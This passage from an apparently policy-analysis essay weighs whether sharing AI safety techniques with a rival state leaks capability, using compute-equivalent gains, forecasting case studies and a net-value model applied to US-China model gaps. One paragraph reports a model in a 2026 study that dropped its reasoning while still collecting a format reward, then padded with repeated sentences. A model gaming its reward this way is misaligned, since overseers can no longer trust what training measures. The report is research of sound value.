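One of their examples is process supervision, the safety technique that rewards each sound step of reasoning. Researchers used it to train a model that picks the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. It beat a version trained only on whether final answers were correct by about 8 percentage points. A larger model, trained with roughly 200 times the compute, had gained 20 points. If performance rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, then

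CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

so process supervision was worth about eight times the training compute on that benchmark. Extra training compute usually improves a model at many things, whereas this gain was in mathematics, so the technique was worth less than eight times the compute overall.

InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends heavily on the benchmark. When people rated how well the model followed instructions, training it to imitate human answers improved the ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then improved them more than a 130-fold increase would have. Multiplying the two gives a CEG above 3,900. The gain was more than 130 on TruthfulQA and two summarization tests, and there was none on many other language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues call the largest figure overly optimistic because RLHF trains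 a model to get exactly those ratings, but it would have been the most useful of the three for predicting sales. CEG can reflect usability if the reviewer includes a benchmark on which ordinary people judge the answers.

The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from other papers, whose authors may have chosen tests that favored their methods. A high CEG can also mean that extra compute hardly helps on that task. One simple extrapolation put the combined gain from better scientific training data and majority voting at 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues considered some such estimates implausible. If no ordinary model can do a task at all, C′ doesn't exist.

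Controlled experiments can measure spillover better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of yearly data collections and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency, compared with 3.7-fold for better recipes. They studied text prediction at a small scale, while safety work mostly happens after pretraining. If the pattern carries over to that work, giving a rival a safety dataset could advance its capabilities much more than giving it the paper that describes the dataset.

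### From compute to months of lead

A government that thinks in months needs one more number, the speed at which the rival would have made the same progress anyway. *Effective compute* is the computing a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms and data. If the rival's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a technique saves it

months = 12 × log(CEG) / log(g)

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gives its author's best guess that better software alone multiplies effective compute by about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other estimates of about 3 or 4 a year. The rival may also be buying more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues,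 2025) cites an estimate that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Combined with a 10-fold software gain, that growth would multiply effective compute by 41 a year.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months saved if CEG is 2 | Months saved if CEG is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (slow software progress) | 12.0 | 36.0 |
| 3× | 7.6 | 22.7 |
| 10× (the newsletter author's best guess) | 3.6 | 10.8 |
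| 41× (the same, with more chips each year) | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 50× (fast software progress) | 2.1 | 6.4 |

On these figures, a technique with a CEG of 8 saves the rival between six months and three years. A government with a threshold of one year could justify either sharing the technique or withholding it. The calculation also treats a gain on one benchmark as a general gain, and assumes that the rival doesn't already have the technique.

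The right value of g is hard to determine for other reasons too. According to the newsletter piece, existing estimates do not fully capture progress in post-training, which includes most safety techniques. A rival that is behind can also progress faster by following work others have already done. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a 2025 forum post, argues that the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability may fall by a factor of about 60 each year, though a commenter considered that too high. At that rate, a CEG of 8 would save a rival only about six months.

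A technique's value can also depend on the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. Switching to the Transformer was equivalent to having 7.9 times the compute at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique is worth 1.1 times the compute in a small training run and 4 times in a run 100,000 times larger. At tenfold growth a year, those gains equal half a month and seven months of growth. A safety team that tests on a small model to save money could therefore badly underestimate the spillover.

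This also affects who gains. RAND argued that efficient designs help developers with fewer chips, but Gundlach and colleagues find that progress has favoured developers with more computing power, because the largest improvements bring the greatest gains at scale. If a safety technique also helps more at larger scale, a sharing state with more chips would gain more from it than its rival. This advantage matters more when both states adopt the technique together than when the sharing state already has it.

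When a state shares several techniques, their combined gain can be smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from a combined set of improvements, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. In such a case, a government that approved techniques one at a time and multiplied their CEGs would overestimate the total. But if it judged each technique alone and kept no total, it could approve many small gains that together make a large one.

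### Pretraining loss as a measure of capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler way to compare developers, using perplexity, or equivalently *pretraining loss*, as a common metric (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Both measure how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Pachocki wanted to help companies agree when to slow down, but a government might want to use the same measure for spillover, because it doesn't run out of hard questions as benchmarks do.

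Pretraining loss would be a poor measure of spillover for most safety techniques. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and behave as a helpful assistant. RLHF happens entirely at that later stage, so its measured spillover would be zero. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example of the capability gains this measure could miss. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

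The published loss figures show how quickly a conversion from loss into months of progress can go out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A technique that lowered loss by 0.022 would have been worth a year of progress at the old rate, but is worth less than two months at the new one. Progress has also sped up on a broader measure of capability, Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

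### Spillover that benchmarks do not record

A reviewer can partly account for usability by asking customers to compare a model with and without a technique. OpenAI's preference ratings for InstructGPT were close to such a test, and they showed that the product would be better. But no test on a model could have predicted how many people would want the product or how Google would respond.

Spillover is even harder to measure when the research doesn't change a model. Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads proposed an explanation of how Transformers work. It offered no technique to switch on and off, no safety score to check for correlation with capabilities, and no improved model to compare with a larger one. Any of these measures could have been applied to H3, an architecture that drew on the explanation, but only after its designers had already used the paper.

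## How well experts have predicted spillover

Because experiments cannot show what other people will do with a technique after its release, a government that adopts the spillover test has to rely partly on forecasts. There seems to be no public record of experts' spillover forecasts that were later scored. There are a few well-known cases and some recent studies of how well people and AI models predict the results of AI research in general.

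| Case | What people said beforehand | What happened | Miss or false alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (2017–2022) | Christiano thought a commercial effect as large as ChatGPT's quite unlikely, as Habryka remembers it | ChatGPT started a boom | Miss, if Habryka remembers correctly |
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI warned of fake news, impersonation and spam | Nine months later, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse | Possible false alarm, but about misuse |
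| Induction heads (2022) | Anthropic's researchers hoped to help with safety problems | Other teams used the idea to make models more efficient | Neither, since there is no known forecast of spillover |
| Process supervision (2023) | OpenAI said it might make models both more capable and better aligned | It helped in mathematics, but DeepSeek later trained a reasoning model without it | Too hedged to score |

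Christiano's view of RLHF was more reasonable than it looks now. His *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* describes an attempt in mid-2017 to apply RLHF to a language model. The model was an LSTM, because the Transformer had not yet come out, and the results were not promising enough to scale up. A reviewer asking then whether RLHF would make language models more useful would have had only one experiment to go on, and its results suggested the wrong answer. Christiano also planned to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, a schedule he later called about 2.5 times too optimistic. If Habryka is right, he also worried too little about the effects of the research.

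### Process supervision

Process supervision rewards a model for each sound step in its reasoning, while *outcome supervision* rewards it only for the final answer. The safety argument for process supervision is that it teaches a model to reason in ways that people can follow and approve of. A model rewarded only for answers may learn to reach them in any way that works, including through bad reasoning or by exploiting the reward.

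In early 2023, experts had little reason to expect a large capability gain from process supervision. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had compared it with outcome supervision on grade-school mathematics in 2022 and found similar final accuracy. A reviewer relying on that result would probably have approved process supervision for sharing.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. Its main experiment had four steps.

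1. They took GPT-4 before any RLHF and trained it to write solutions one step to a line.
2. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team mostly chose solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer, because correcting them taught the reward model more.
3. The team trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.
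4. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics questions. The reward model picked the solution with the highest score.

Suppose one solution has three steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30 of being correct, and another has three steps at 0.80 each. Multiplying the probabilities gives the first a score of 0.27 and the second 0.51. The reward model therefore picks the second because of one doubtful step in the first, even though the first solution's other two steps are almost certainly right.

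The table below gives the percentage of problems solved. The second column of results comes from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each question.

| How the solution was chosen | MATH (500 problems) | Recent exams (234 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Process-supervised reward model | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Outcome-supervised reward model | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Most common answer | 69.6 | 61.3 |

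The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not quite fair. Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with smaller models, using the large reward model in place of human labellers and giving every method the same solutions. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. To explain DeepMind's result, they suggested that a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that its advantage appears when developers collect more. A reviewer's forecast would therefore have depended on the size of the experiment they had read about.

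OpenAI expected the gain to encourage adoption and did not treat it as a reason for caution. Its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), described a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. OpenAI released all the labels. It also said that nobody knew whether the results would extend beyond mathematics, but that if they did, the method might be both more capable and more aligned. The experiment measured only problem-solving, so a reviewer would have had to weigh a measured capability gain against a safety benefit supported by argument.

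Other researchers soon replaced the human labellers with an automatic estimate. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four such projects. In the usual version, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. This is much cheaper than human labelling, but it rewards steps for leading to the right answer rather than for having a person's approval, so it keeps the capability gain and loses much of the safety argument.

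The link between process supervision and later reasoning models appears weak. DeepSeek tried process supervision while developing R1 and gave it up, and many other developers reward only the final answer and its format. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why this can work. Under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes needs at most moderately more data than learning from steps, and any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. OpenAI has not published enough about its reasoning models to show how much process supervision contributed to them. On the public evidence, someone who predicted in 2023 that process supervision would be the main route to such models would have overestimated its spillover.

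Some evidence supports OpenAI's warning about outcome supervision. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model with rewards for correct predictions and correct formatting. Partway through training, one version stopped writing any reasoning but still received the format reward. When the team penalised short answers, the model repeated the same three or four sentences before predicting. In some versions, first training the model on examples of reasoning prevented this.

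### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. The company warned that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had released their own copy.

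OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 may have been a false alarm, as many people remember it, but the staged release might also have prevented some misuse, and nine months is a short time in which to look for misuse. GPT-2 may also have been too weak to be worth misusing, in which case the warning was early, not wrong. In addition, OpenAI was forecasting what malicious users would do with a finished model, which is a different question from how much a safety technique would help a competitor.

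The GPT-2 episode shows how people can focus on the wrong thing. In September 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, its researchers published their work on training GPT-2 with human preferences, along with code. That training method helped launch ChatGPT, although GPT-2 itself was obsolete within a couple of years.

### Predicting which idea will work

Researchers predict results in their field whenever they decide what to work on, and a few studies have tested how well they do it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, removed the results, and asked which idea had performed better on most of a set of benchmarks. The study recruited 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics, including alignment.

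The experts' majority votes were right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, about as good as tossing a coin. Counting only the best expert on each topic raised this to 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their results on the same pairs, so luck inflates the figure. The experts also agreed with each other little more than chance would produce. An expert's answer matched their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins.

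These results probably make experts look a little worse than they are. The 45 pairs came from a deliberately difficult set, and each expert spent an average of only nine minutes on a pair, whereas a government reviewer could spend weeks. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.

Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs, 77% of a full set of 1,585, and 63.6% of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. Without the training, GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing, so most of the system's skill came from training on the results of earlier ideas. Nobody has a comparable set of past spillovers to train a model on.

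Mule and colleagues found a similar pattern with 11,488 pairs of ideas. Their small trained model got 77.1% of the test pairs right, and GPT-5, without special training, got 61.1%. Guessing would score about 25%, because a correct answer counted only if the model picked the same winner after the researchers swapped the order of the ideas. On newer pairs from outside language processing, both models fell to about 46%. A forecaster who has learned one field may not be much use in another, which makes spillover hard to predict because a safety result can end up in a different kind of work.

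People did better in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). Given the same background evidence about 100 AI-related advances, they answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers told them to skip any events they recognised, but hindsight may still have helped because they were recruited after many of the events had happened. It may also be easier to judge whether an advance is feasible than to predict which of two plausible methods will work better.

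### How large the effect will be

A spillover forecast needs to predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five recent models could predict how much each of 269 ideas would change a machine-learning system's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, but its predictions explained only 49% of the variation in outcomes.

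Opus 5.5 did worst on the ideas that mattered most. When an idea improved a score by two standard deviations, the model had on average predicted about 1.2. All five models showed this pattern, which Bansal and colleagues describe as underestimating large changes. Any sensible forecaster with incomplete information would show it too, because nobody can tell beforehand which promising idea will be exceptional. Their figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the real improvement averaged about 0.49/0.61 = 0.8, so its predictions were if anything slightly too large.

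This matters for the rule E[S] ≤ t because a reviewer's estimates of expected spillover can be right on average across a hundred techniques and still be far too low for the one that turns out like RLHF. Better calibration would not fix that, so a government that fears rare, large losses more than frequent small ones would have to look at the range of possible outcomes as well as the average.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments, given the results of earlier experiments in the same project. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from guessing that each score would equal the last and the minimum error possible given random variation between runs. *rTaste* (2026) had six models forecast whether experiments they had designed would pass a threshold they had set. The models' own reading and search did not measurably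 improve their forecasts. Neither study had people make the same predictions, so they can't show whether a government would do better to ask a model or an expert.

### Scores before and after the work

Scientists usually judge ideas in advance through peer review. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such judgements match reviews of the finished work. They had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours carrying out one idea, written by either an expert or a language model. Expert reviewers had scored the ideas beforehand, and 58 experts, including some of the same people, reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Six of the projects were about safety.

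| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers had clearly overrated the AI ideas. They also misjudged the effectiveness of individual human ideas, but the average score did not change because they overrated some and underrated others. Across individual ideas, scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the correlation was moderately negative for the AI ideas' "excitement".

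The reviewers' comments help explain this. Before the work was done, they often assumed that a method would succeed and asked whether success would be interesting. Afterwards they looked at whether it had worked, and they noticed high computing costs and missing comparisons that almost nobody had raised earlier. A spillover reviewer could easily make the same mistake in reverse, by judging a technique by its intended use. The sample was small, though, and every idea concerned new ways of prompting a language model, so the results may not apply to research that involves training one.

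Experts in other sciences have shown some ability to judge which results they can predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested experts and AI models on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts answered only about 20% correctly, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The AI models of the time showed no such pattern. If AI safety researchers can judge their own forecasts this well, a government could act on the confident ones and, when researchers say they can't tell, perhaps delay a release until someone has run more tests.

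### Why spillover is harder to forecast

The forecasts in all these studies concern results that follow directly from an experiment. Spillover usually depends on several further events. Suppose a technique matters commercially only if another laboratory adapts it, the adapted version works in large models, and customers want the result. A reviewer who gives each of these a 30% chance, assuming the ones before it have happened, will estimate the chance of all three at 0.3³, or 2.7%. If each chance is really 50%, the correct figure is 12.5%, so fairly modest errors at each stage make the forecast too low by a factor of almost five.

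Later inventions can also change how useful a technique is, as the Transformer did for RLHF within months of the failed LSTM prototype. Ren and colleagues concluded that people find it hard to say in advance even which safety benchmarks are unrelated to general capability, even though this is a fact about existing models.

Few people write their forecasts down, and without a number and a date, each side can remember having been roughly right. Christiano's early view of RLHF, for example, is known mainly from Habryka's memory, and Habryka suggested checking old comment threads to confirm it.

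The remembered cases are also a biased sample. People discuss RLHF because it became widely used, but few people write about a technique that improved safety slightly and affected nothing else. Suppose researchers publish 500 safety techniques and ten of them have large spillovers. A reviewer who called every one harmless would be right 98% of the time, but a history of famous cases would contain only the ten mistakes. Most false alarms are missing too, which biases the sample in the other direction. If a laboratory withholds a technique for fear of spillover, nobody finds out whether the fear was justified. GPT-2 is an exception because OpenAI announced what it was withholding and then released it.

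### What a scored record would need

Forecasters would have to write down their estimates before release, for every technique in a defined group, not just the worrying ones. Each forecast would need an outcome others could check, such as whether the technique gives a compute-equivalent gain above 3 on named benchmarks within three years. Some outcomes should cover products, such as whether the technique is standard in the best-selling AI assistants by then. The forecasters should also say when they expect a rival to find the technique independently.

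The Brier score, averaged over all the techniques, can then grade the forecasts:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability of a large spillover, and o is 1 if the spillover happened and 0 if it did not. In the earlier example, ten of the 500 techniques have large spillovers.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Says 20% for every technique | 0.052 |
| Says 2% for every technique | 0.020 |
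| Says 50% for the ten and 1% for the rest | 0.005 |

The second forecaster knows only how common large spillovers are, but still easily beats the first, who predicts them too often. An expert panel would need to beat 0.020 to show that its judgement of individual techniques was useful. Large spillovers are so rare that a record of 50 techniques would contain about one, too few to tell skill from luck.

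Forecasts about withheld techniques would still be hard to check. A government could check some of them by delaying some borderline releases instead of cancelling them, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and scoring the forecasts after release. It could also watch for other laboratories publishing the same ideas.

Waiting three years for results is slow in such a fast-moving field. Wen and colleagues' method suggests a partial shortcut, which is to have an AI model predict the influence of safety papers that appeared after its training data ends and whose influence is already visible. The outcomes would not be in the model's training data, whereas a human expert asked today about RLHF could hardly ignore ChatGPT.

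## What a rival gains that it would not have found alone

How much a government loses by sharing a technique depends on the rival's *counterfactual gain*, meaning what the rival gets from sharing beyond what it would soon have found, copied or bought. Even a perfect forecast of the technique's spillover is therefore not enough to estimate that loss. The safety benefit also depends on timing, because sharing prevents only the accidents that would have happened before the rival made its systems safer by itself.

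### A simple model

The following formula is an illustration with invented numbers. It gives the net value to the sharing state of handing over a technique:

V = a·r·Ts − b·k·Tc

- a is the chance that the rival uses the technique for safety, and b is the chance that it uses the technique for capability.
- r is the yearly benefit to the sharing state if the rival's systems are safer, and k is the yearly cost if they are more capable.
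- Ts and Tc are the years until the rival would have adopted the safety use and the capability use without help.

Suppose an American laboratory has a new way of checking an AI agent's work. The rival has an even chance of using it to prevent accidents (a = 0.5), which would be worth 4 units a year to the United States (r = 4). A unit could be a billion dollars of expected damage. No customer is asking for this use, so the rival would take two years to develop it alone (Ts = 2). The rival would almost certainly also use the method to build more reliable products (b = 0.9), which would cost the United States 6 units a year (k = 6), but it would have done that alone in six months (Tc = 0.5).

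V = 0.5 × 4 × 2 − 0.9 × 6 × 0.5 = 4 − 2.7 = +1.3

If the rival would have needed a year for the capability use, the answer changes sign:

V = 0.5 × 4 × 2 − 0.9 × 6 × 1 = 4 − 5.4 = −1.4

The break-even point is Tc = 4/5.4 = 0.74 years, or about nine months. A government that doesn't know whether its rival is six months or a year from finding the technique can't tell whether to share it, even if it knows everything else exactly.

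A spillover test that measures only the size of the gain can therefore rank techniques in the wrong order. Both techniques in the table below have a safety benefit of 4, and b is still 0.9.

| Technique | Yearly cost (k) | Years until the rival has it anyway (Tc) | Cost of sharing | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes a fault that keeps customers away | 12 | 0.25 | 2.7 | +1.3 |
| Speeds up an obscure stage of training | 3 | 2 | 5.4 | −1.4 |

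The first technique is still the better one to share, even though it has four times the spillover. Real techniques probably follow this pattern to some extent, because companies search hardest for whatever will sell, and competitors can learn what to look for from a successful product. But companies can also overlook something valuable for years, and people still disagree about whether they would have developed RLHF without its safety-minded inventors.

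There is an important exception. With some techniques the rival can't take the capability use without the safety use. Ts and Tc are then the same number, T, and the formula becomes

V = T(a·r − b·k)

With the numbers above, this is −3.4T. Sharing is a net loss for any T, but a small one if the rival was about to find the technique anyway. The best techniques to share are those the rival would soon use for capabilities on its own but would neglect to use for safety. A set of hacking puzzles might qualify, since a company that wants a better hacking model will write its own puzzles but may not test its models for dangerous hacking ability before release.

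The model also leaves out what the sharing state gets back. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, argues that talking to Chinese officials about AI lets Washington see where China is going and what its weaknesses are. Chow (2026) reports her remarks in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials can presumably read them too and may be more guarded as a result.

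### When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

Earlier research on misuse also emphasized what people would have learned anyway. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing a result does more to help people who would prevent harm than people who would cause it.

They consider whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, which they call *counterfactual possession*, and whether attackers can understand and apply it. They ask the same two questions about defenders and add three conditions: publication has to bring more people to work on a solution, a good solution has to exist, and it has to be easy enough to spread.

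Flaws in software usually meet these conditions. Attackers can often find a flaw by themselves, the software's maker can repair it within weeks, and an automatic update delivers the repair to every user. Flaws in locks are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Nuclear engineering meets the conditions even less well, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

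Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI research is often closer to research on locks than to software security, because the weaknesses it exposes are hard to fix. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They were writing soon after the GPT-2 dispute, in which several researchers had defended openness with arguments taken from software security.

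They also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain most from publication because they can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A deep insight helps strong teams that had not quite reached it. Code helps weaker teams, since strong ones can rebuild it from the paper, and a finished model helps people who cannot afford to train one.

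When the recipient is a rival state, the attacker and the defender may be the same company, which will use a monitor both to prevent accidents and to win customers. Much of the danger is also accidental. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss accidents only in an appendix, where they note that repairing the technology itself can often reduce the harm. A safety technique is this kind of repair, so that part of their framework favours sharing. But they set aside "structural risks" such as military instability, which make up much of k.

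A state with excellent researchers is near the top of the Goldilocks zone or above it, so a paper should help it less than it helps a criminal gang. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that states may be the hardest actors to influence by withholding research. But they warn against judging a publication only by its most capable readers, because everyone else can read it too. A government could keep the technique from those other readers by giving it to the rival privately, at least until the rival publishes it.

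They also reject the common excuse for publishing that another team will soon publish the same thing. A researcher should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose ten American laboratories have the same technique, and each expects one of the others to publish it within six months. Each sets Tc at half a year, finds that V is +1.3, and publishes. If none had published, the rival might have needed a year to find it, and V would have been −1.4. A government that can set one rule for all its laboratories should use the longer time. It still has to allow for discoveries by the rival's own researchers, because its rule does not bind them.

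### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between the best American and Chinese models gives a rough idea of Tc. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and by seven months on average. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

The gap then seemed to shrink. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier, and as good at hacking as an Anthropic model only four months older. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat the leading American models in a web design test and upset the belief in Washington that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Nathan Lambert's newsletter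 Interconnects put the new gap at perhaps three to five months. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put it at no less than four months and probably six.

By November the direction was less clear. New American rules had limited Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind.

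The table below puts some of these gaps into the model in place of Tc and keeps the other invented inputs as they were.

| Estimate | Gap in months | Net value of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest gap, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 4 | +2.2 |
| GLM-5.2 overall (CAISI) | 6 | +1.3 |
| Average gap, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | 8 | +0.4 |
| Upper figure from November 2026 (Ahmed) | 9 | about 0 |
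| Longest gap, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 14 | −2.3 |

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the best models from the two countries differed by only 2.7% in performance. Small differences in scores can hide large differences in ability when every leading model does well on the test. On one set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI measured 98.6% for GLM-5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

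*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found a larger gap than the headlines suggested. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 other tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved in about 20.

These comparisons cover only released models, so they miss whatever a laboratory keeps private. They also measure whole systems, which reflect the developer's chips and data as well as its methods. A Chinese company may know a technique and still be eight months behind because it has too few chips to use it at full scale.

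### How quickly rivals reproduce a method

The time taken to reproduce a particular method is closer to what the model needs, and reasoning models are the case with the clearest dates. OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. The company showed that a model could do much better by reasoning at length before answering, but did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released R1, with an account of how it had trained the model, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. This was only 46 days after OpenAI released the full o1 in ChatGPT.

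A little over four months after OpenAI released o1-mini, its small reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. R1's score was about 139, compared with 137 for o1-mini and 143 for the full o1.

Four months probably understates how long reproduction usually takes. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, in February 2024, so it had a good part of the method before OpenAI announced anything. Interconnects describes R1 as an unusually quick change of direction that beat many American companies to a reasoning model. A single famous success is also a poor guide to the average, and nobody has a list of the American methods that Chinese laboratories failed to reproduce or never noticed.

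The 2026 cases are less informative about methods. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2's overall ability after six months, but Zhipu (now Z.ai) may have used different methods. Interconnects attributes Kimi K3 to good work in known areas such as data, algorithms and training tasks, which suggests Moonshot had few secrets left to discover.

Reproduction takes longer when nobody has seen a product. Huawei's method for shrinking a model's memory came out more than two years after the published research on induction heads that inspired it, and that research gave other companies no product to compete with. Rivals were quicker to reproduce OpenAI's o1, which everyone could try. Both cases fit the idea that rivals find commercially valuable techniques soonest.

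### Copying from a model's answers

A rival can sometimes obtain the effect of a technique without learning the technique. In *distillation*, for example, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

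Distillation is attractive to companies that are short of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, reports that the White House and all the leading American laboratories have accused Chinese firms of illicit distillation, which can reproduce some of a model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

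Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Seth (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that unauthorised distillation is helping Chinese rivals close the gap quickly, but the company was arguing for tighter export controls on its competitors at the time. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique that Americans have recast as theft. Mowshowitz's view is between these two, judging Kimi K3 to be "somewhat distilled".

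The spillover test depends on whether a technique changes a model's answers. Training that makes a model clearer, more cautious or better at explaining its reasoning does, so a rival can copy much of the effect from a public product, and Tc is short whether or not the government shares the method. A monitor that runs alongside the model, or a tool for examining its internal workings, leaves little in the answers for a rival to copy.

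American policy can change these times. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that the new computing rules, together with OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks on distillation, were delaying Zhipu's GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to need 12 or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. If Tc doubled in the same way, the result in the worked example would fall from +1.3 to −1.4. Successful controls on chips and copying can therefore strengthen the case for withholding safety research, because the rival has fewer other ways to get what the research contains. The effect may be weaker in practice, since a company without chips also has less use for a new technique.

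### Whether Chinese developers would use it for safety

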